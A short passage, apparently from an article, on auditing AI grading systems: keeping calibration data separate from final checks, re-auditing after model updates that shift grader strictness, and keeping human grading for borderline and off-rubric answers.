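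Anyone who uses human grades to adjust the grader needs a different set of answers for the final check. Nagl cites research in which model updates shifted judges' strictness by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, so the whole audit should be repeated after an update.

Even when a grader passes the audit, a person should still grade some answers, such as those near the pass mark or those that use an approach the rubric doesn't cover. This can remove much of the saving. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, human graders had to grade about 70% of the items for the combined system to match human accuracy.
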